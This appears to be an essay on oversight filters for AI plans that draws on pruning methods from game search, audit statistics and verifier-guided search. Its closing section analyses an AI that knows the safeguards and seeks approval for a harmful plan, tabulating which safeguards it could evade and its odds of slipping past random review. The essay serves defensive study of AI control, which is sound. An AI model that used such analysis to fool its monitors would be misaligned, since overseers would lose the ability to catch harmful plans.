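The automatic check objected to all but six of the commands that people refused. Both objected to 137 commands and at least one objected to 943, so the rule for combining their decisions is very important.

| Rule | Dangerous commands blocked |
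|---|---|
| Person alone | 13.6% |
| Automatic check alone | 89.0% |
| Block if either objects | 89.6% |
| Block only if both object | 13.0% |

In the third row, the person reviews everything and adds half a percentage point. In the last row, the person reviews after the automatic check and can overrule it, and nearly all of the check's benefit disappears. In practice, a person might look harder at a command that a program had already flagged, so the real figure could be much higher.

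Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers might be more careful with their own files, though the company's usage data suggest that they approve 97 percent of such requests. When Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it suggests that they examine a few large decisions more closely than hundreds of small ones.

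### Averages that hide unusual dangers

Suppose one danger in ten is unfamiliar, and a filter catches 99 percent of the familiar ones and 50 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 50 = 94.1 percent.

The screen's overall detection rate looks respectable, but 85 percent of the dangers it misses are unfamiliar. If the developers retrain it to catch 99.9 percent of familiar dangers but only 45 percent of unfamiliar ones, the overall rate still rises, to 94.4 percent.

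If both stages must agree to block a plan, adding a second stage can widen the gap between the catch rates for familiar and unfamiliar dangers. If the second stage has the same catch rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, the two together block 98 percent of familiar dangers but only 25 percent of unfamiliar ones. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second stage releases nothing that the first caught, and the figure for unfamiliar dangers stays at 50 percent. Different blind spots are therefore harmful under this rule, although they would be useful if either stage could block a plan alone.

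The overall figure also depends on which dangers the developers include in the test. The same filter would score 98.5 percent if one danger in 100 were unfamiliar, and 74.5 percent if half were. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by reporting results separately for 52 real dangerous actions and 1,000 artificial ones. Pooling them would have given a miss rate of about 6 percent, mostly reflecting the artificial actions, and hidden the 17 percent miss rate on the real ones.

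The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. If a tenth of the cases were unfamiliar, there would be about five, far too few to tell a filter that catches half of unfamiliar dangers from one that catches four-fifths. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody recognised.

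## Safeguards that keep or recover discarded options

Designers can't test a filter on dangers nobody has recognised, but they can make its rejections less final or measure how often it is wrong. Game programmers have tried many ways of doing this, and researchers have adapted some of them to language models.

### Looking less closely instead of not at all

Verified null-move pruning checks some cuts before making them. Late move reductions, which became popular in chess programs in 2005, replace the cut with a shallower search. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* describes the usual procedure:

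1. The program puts the most promising moves first and searches the first three or four to full depth.
2. If none of them is good enough to settle the position, it searches many of the other moves less deeply.
3. If one of those scores better than the best move so far, the program does a re-search of it at full depth.

The program Weiss shortens the search of a quiet move (one that is neither a capture nor a promotion) by

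1.35 + ln(depth) · ln(move number) / 2.75

turns. With ten turns left, the fourth move loses about 2.5 turns and the twentieth about 3.9. A capture in twentieth place loses only 2.3, because Weiss uses a gentler formula for captures. With reductions like these, searching one turn deeper often less than doubles the work. Alpha-beta alone multiplies it by about 5.5 even in the best case, if each position has thirty moves. The tests that bmc4 described put the value of late move reductions in Stockfish at about 98 Elo points, compared with 22 for null-move pruning.

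Programmers usually judge rules for skipping moves by playing thousands of games. gavanewijk's *ROC analysis of Late Move Reductions* uses a method that takes less computation. It records what a full search found for moves in many positions, then tests different skipping rules on the same data. When the program was allowed to wrongly skip only about 0.1 percent of the moves that needed a full search, it could still skip about 85 percent of those that didn't. Rules that ignored the result of the shallow search, and used only facts such as a move's place in the list, were much less accurate. The 0.1 percent limit was arbitrary, and the data could not show how much a wrong skip would hurt the program's play in a game.

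An overseer could treat objections to a plan this way. In the earlier debate example, Bob examined the five most likely of 20 objections and never reached the decisive one, which ranked twelfth. Suppose a full examination takes an hour and a brief look takes five minutes. Fully examining five objections, looking briefly at the other 15, and then fully examining two that look stronger than expected takes 8 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 20 hours to examine all of them fully. Bob finds the decisive objection if a five-minute look is enough to make it one of those two.

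If five minutes isn't long enough, nothing triggers the second look. This probably happened to Stockfish in Plaskett's puzzle, where it found the sacrifice only by repeating the whole search at greater depth. An overseer who reviews each plan only once has no later chance to recover a discarded option.

### Setting the cut by measured error

Michael Buro's ProbCut makes the risk of a cut explicit. Buro (1995) observed that shallow and deep searches of the same position usually give similar scores, so a program can use the shallow score to estimate how likely the deep one is to fall outside the range that matters. The model is a straight line with random error:

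v = a · v′ + b + e,

where v′ is the shallow score, v is the deep score, and e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The programmer estimates a, b and σ by searching thousands of positions to both depths. If the program can prune whenever v is at least beta, it does so when

v′ ≥ (beta + tσ − b) / a.

The number t sets the required confidence. At t = 1, the model gives at least an 84 percent chance that the deep search would have agreed.

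Jiang and Buro, in *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*, fitted this model to about 2,700 positions searched by Crafty. For middlegame searches of four and eight turns, a was 1.02 and σ was 82 hundredths of a pawn. If beta is one pawn, and b is taken as 0 to keep the example simple, the shallow score has to reach these values before the program can cut:

| Required confidence | t | Shallow score needed |
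|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.0 | 1.78 pawns |
| 93% | 1.5 | 2.19 pawns |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.46 pawns |

The strictest setting saves little work because few positions qualify. In Crafty, even t = 1.5 made the search no faster than null-move pruning alone. With t = 1, the average depth in 30 seconds rose only from 11.5 turns to 11.6, and the program played no better. But when neither side used null moves, the version with ProbCut won a 64-game match 40–24, which suggests that ProbCut and null-move pruning mostly prune the same positions.

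An extended version with several pairs of depths reached 12.0 turns and scored 59.4 percent against the original Crafty. Jiang and Buro calculated that a score above about 59 percent in 64 games was unlikely to be luck. But 59.4 percent was the best result from matches with different settings, some of which scored around 50 percent, so it probably overstates the gain. ProbCut works better in Othello, where null moves are no use because passing is often an advantage. Buro (2002), in *Multi-ProbCut Search*, reports that it won 74 percent of the points in 70 games and that the best t was about 1.5.

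The fitted error model also leaves out the worst mistakes. In about one position in 1,000, the eight-turn search found a checkmate that the four-turn search had missed. Jiang and Buro excluded these positions because Crafty represents checkmate by an arbitrary large number, which would have distorted the fit. Under this model, an error of even ten pawns is more than twelve standard deviations from the mean and should almost never happen.

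Overseers can copy the method by giving a few thousand cases both a quick score and a full review, then using the differences to set a threshold. They would need to count disastrous disagreements separately, since a filter with a small typical error can still miss a catastrophe once in 1,000 cases. They would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the plans changed, because Jiang and Buro found different values even for the middlegame and endgame of the same game.

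### Guaranteeing every option some attention

Late move reductions and ProbCut both rely on a shallow search to reveal that an option is better than it looks. A search can also reserve some attention for options that look bad. AlphaGo Zero did this during its training games by adding random noise to the policy prior of each move in the current position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule:

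P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a),

where p(a) is the network's probability and η(a) is the noise. The noise is deliberately uneven, so a few moves get a large boost and most get almost none. With 250 legal moves, a given move has roughly a 3 percent chance of getting enough noise to lift its prior above 0.01. In the earlier example, raising a move's prior from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut its wait from about a million visits to about 150.

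A move with a 3 percent chance of getting a boost in each search has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one over 100 searches of similar positions. If the move turns out well, the network learns to give it a higher prior in later games.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's forced visits. During training, any move from the current position that has been visited once gets at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits. With P = 0.01 and N = 800, the minimum is four visits. The extra visits help when a good move looks bad at first, as a sacrifice often does.

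Gradual widening starts with a few options and adds more as the search continues. In *Progressive Strategies for Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2008), Chaslot and colleagues had their Go program keep only the moves that a heuristic ranked highest, then restore the others one by one. If the program starts with five moves, it restores the move ranked k once the position has had

A · B^(k − 5)

visits. With A = 50 and B = 1.3, the tenth move returns after about 190 visits, the twentieth after about 2,600 and the fiftieth after 6.7 million. The method made their program considerably stronger. It discards nothing permanently, but a counterintuitive move with a low rank may wait longer than any real search lasts.

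These methods don't always carry over to language models unchanged. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate as its budget grew, on grade-school word problems and on a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. They replaced the root noise with Gumbel sampling, which draws a random set of distinct options and favours those with higher priors. Sequential halving then divides each round's visits equally among the remaining options and drops the worse half. With 16 options and 64 visits, every option in the set gets one visit, but half are dropped after it.

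The simplest equivalent for an overseer is to choose some cases for full review at random. Suppose a team has 1,000 plans and time for 100 full reviews. It reviews the 90 most promising plans and ten chosen at random from the other 910. If one excellent plan is among those 910, the team has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. The team could have used those ten reviews on the plans ranked just below the top 90. Random selection therefore seems a poor use of reviews if the team does it once, but it is more useful if similar plans keep coming up and the team corrects its filter after each discovery, as AlphaGo Zero's training did.

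### Going back when a line disappoints

Keeping random or dissimilar lines helps beam search, but once a line is gone the search cannot return to it. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, designed a method called VGB that can erase its latest step and try another. The verifier estimates how likely each partial answer is to end well. At each point the program either stays where it is, with probability ½, or moves one step, choosing at random with these weights:

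- for each possible next step, the language model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result
- for going back, the verifier's score for the current partial answer

Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.2. The model gives one next step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the results score 0.10 and 0.05. The forward weights are 0.06 and 0.02, so when the program moves, it goes back with probability

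0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 71 percent.

If the scores were all accurate, a partial answer's score would equal the weighted average of the scores after it, and the program would go back exactly half the time. It goes back more often when the next steps score lower than the current score implied, and less often when they score higher.

Without backtracking, small verifier errors can compound and do great harm. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. The verifier is accurate except that it overrates strings ending in a by, say, 10 percent. A program that never backtracks then chooses a about 52 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters, the string made entirely of b's becomes about 130 times less likely than it should be, because the verifier underrated this correct string relative to the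 alternative at every step.

VGB corrects this bias completely if two assumptions hold. The program must have an exact check for finished answers, and every score for a partial answer must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. The running time of each attempt then grows roughly as

H² · (1 + ε)⁴,

where H is the number of steps. An attempt may stop at an unfinished answer, so the program needs up to about H attempts. For 100 steps this comes to around a million moves, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Writing complete strings at random and checking them would produce a correct one about once in 400 quadrillion tries.

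The second assumption often fails for counterintuitive answers. If a verifier is wrong by at most a factor of two, the time per attempt rises 16-fold. If it scores a viable line a thousand times too low, the bound on that time rises by a factor of a trillion. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for verifiers that are accurate only on average, but it allows the program to miss a small share of the correct answers, which could be the unusual ones.

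The experiments with VGB were small. One used strings of 32 brackets, and another had a language model with half a billion parameters write tests for a simple Python function. In the second, VGB's test lengths matched the intended distribution better than those from a forward-only search (an error of 70 versus 92), but the two methods produced almost the same share of distinct tests. Most of the gains required extra computation.

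A plan for running a power grid or reorganising a company usually lacks the exact final check that a mathematical answer or a program may have. Backtracking can still help, because a reviewer who reaches a disappointing stage can go back to a rejected alternative. But without a final check, the search is not guaranteed to correct the verifier's bias.

A search could also be more thorough where the verifier is likely to be wrong. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, found that process reward models are more uncertain and less reliable when scoring reasoning unlike their training data. They argue that a search should account for this uncertainty.

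*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tested a version of this idea with the search whose extra computation made reasoning models less accurate. A second model predicted when the verifier's scores were unreliable. Its predictions were good on new examples similar to its training data, but the search did no better than ordinary beam search, even on models trained to follow instructions. This is probably because the search exposes both the verifier and the second model to unfamiliar reasoning, where the warnings are as unreliable as the scores. The result is evidence against one design, but the same problem could affect any filter that determines for itself when it needs outside help.

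### Cutting now and settling the debt later

A search can safely discard options without proof that they can be ignored, as long as it records them and checks them before relying on the result. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) used this method on a very large scale to prove that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The researchers first calculated the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then worked forward from the start of the game until they reached those results. To decide what to examine first, their program provisionally treated a position as won or lost if its evaluation was beyond a threshold. Once it had a complete argument on that basis, it raised the threshold and went back to the positions that no longer qualified. It repeated this until no part of the argument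 depended on an evaluation.

The provisional cuts affected only the order of the work, so a wrong one could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong. Sound pruning still kept the proof to about 10^14 calculations, far fewer than the number of positions. Even so, the project began in 1989 and took 18 years, with some interruptions.

An overseer could approve the early, reversible stages of a plan while keeping a list of every objection dismissed as unlikely. Someone would then have to examine the whole list before the first irreversible stage. If there are 40 objections and each takes 15 minutes, the postponed review will take ten hours. The method fails if a deadline arrives before the review is finished and the overseer goes ahead anyway.

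The checkers program could list everything it had postponed because the rules determine every legal move. But nobody can list every possible objection to a plan, even with more time, and an objection that nobody thought of is never recorded as something to check later.

### Cutting only on proof

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses exact checks before a process reward model, which is a learned verifier, scores anything. A language model writes each step of a science problem in a fixed format, choosing from more than 120 permitted operations. An ordinary program then recalculates the result, checks the units and discards any step that fails. The process reward model ranks the remaining steps.

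The search keeps eight lines and writes four next steps for each, producing 32 candidates at a time. If a quarter fail the exact check, the learned verifier scores only 24. The exact check takes very little computation, so the search can use the computation saved on scoring to consider more candidates.

A step can pass a check because its units match and its arithmetic is right, yet still be wrong because it uses, for example, an object's initial velocity where it needs the final velocity. Zi and colleagues trained the learned verifier on 140,000 mistakes of this kind, but dropping a step because of its low score is still forward pruning.

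The calculation check is exact only for reasoning the format can express, and the format can also exclude good reasoning. An unusual solution may need an operation that isn't on the list. A separate model extracts the known quantities from the question, and it captured all of them in 95.2 percent of cases. In the rest, a correct step might have no valid way to refer to a quantity it needs.

When checking a finished answer exactly takes little effort, overseers don't need to reject anything for being implausible. For example, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes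 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

OpenAI refuted an assumption on which computer scientists had based many other results. A reviewer who ranked claims by plausibility would probably have put such a refutation near the bottom. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that it came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The computer check didn't depend on how surprising the theorem was. If 1,000 people submitted formal proofs and each took an hour of computer time to check, a journal could check them all.

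This safeguard protects a surprising answer only after someone has found it. A model searching for a proof must still choose which ideas to pursue and could drop the right one early. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation without human input, so at least some systems pursue ideas that experts would have doubted.

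People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is manageable for a theorem about 3-SAT, but no one knows how to write "this plan will not cause serious harm" in a form a proof checker could verify. Overseers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a program never writes outside a certain folder, and use judgement for the rest.

### Auditing what the filter discarded

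When there is no cheap, exact check, an overseer can take a random sample of discarded cases and review them in full. This estimates how often the filter is wrong. The sample has to be large if wrong discards are rare. If one discard in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would contain no wrong ones about

0.999^3000 = 5 percent

of the time. So a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of about one in 1,000.

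| Discards reviewed, none wrong | Error rate could still be | Wrong discards among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

At 20 minutes per review, 3,000 reviews take 1,000 hours. Ruling out even 100 wrong discards in a million would take ten times as long.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes seem likely can uncover more of them. Suppose 1,000 of a million discards are wrong, and 900 of those are among the 50,000 cases that least resemble the filter's training data. A random sample of 3,000 from all discards would contain three wrong ones on average, while the same number drawn at random from the unusual cases would contain 54. But the second sample provides no information about the other 950,000 discards, so an overseer should keep some of the audit fully random.

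The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong discard. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with an error rate of one in 500. To measure how often the auditor recognises wrong discards, the overseer could secretly add correct but unusual answers to the sample and count how many the auditor accepts. Mixing in some cases that the filter approved would also help, because the auditor couldn't assume that the filter had rejected every case in the sample.

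An audit of approved plans can similarly estimate how many dangers the filter misses. It is better at measuring common problems than at catching a rare disaster. If one of a million approved plans is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

### Shared errors and deliberate attacks

Most of these safeguards use a second judgement to correct the first, so they work best when the two make different mistakes. But an adversary can look for cases that both get wrong. The table covers the case of an AI that knows how the safeguard works and wants a harmful plan approved.

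| Safeguard | If both judgements share the error | If an adversary looks for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Brief look, then re-search | Fails, because nothing looks surprising | Fails if the plan looks ordinary in a brief review |
| Threshold from measured error | Fails, because the measurement doesn't show the error | Fails if the plan is unlike the measured cases |
| Random attention | The plan may get a full review, but the reviewer misjudges it | Still works on the share chosen at random |
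| Backtracking | Works if the final check is exact | The same, though the search may take far longer |
| Provisional cuts | Fails, because the later review repeats the mistake | Fails if the decisive objection never reaches the list |
| Cuts only on proof | Works for whatever the proof covers | The adversary has to use something the proof leaves out |
| Random audit | Underestimates the error rate | Can easily miss a single harmful plan |

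Random full review is one of the few safeguards here that an adversary can't avoid by making a plan look ordinary, provided it can't predict which plans will be selected. Suppose the overseer fully reviews 5 percent of plans at random before they run. A system that submits one harmful plan has a 95 percent chance of avoiding review. If it needs 20 such plans to succeed, the overseer has about a 64 percent chance of reviewing at least one. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful plans they examine, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 40 percent.
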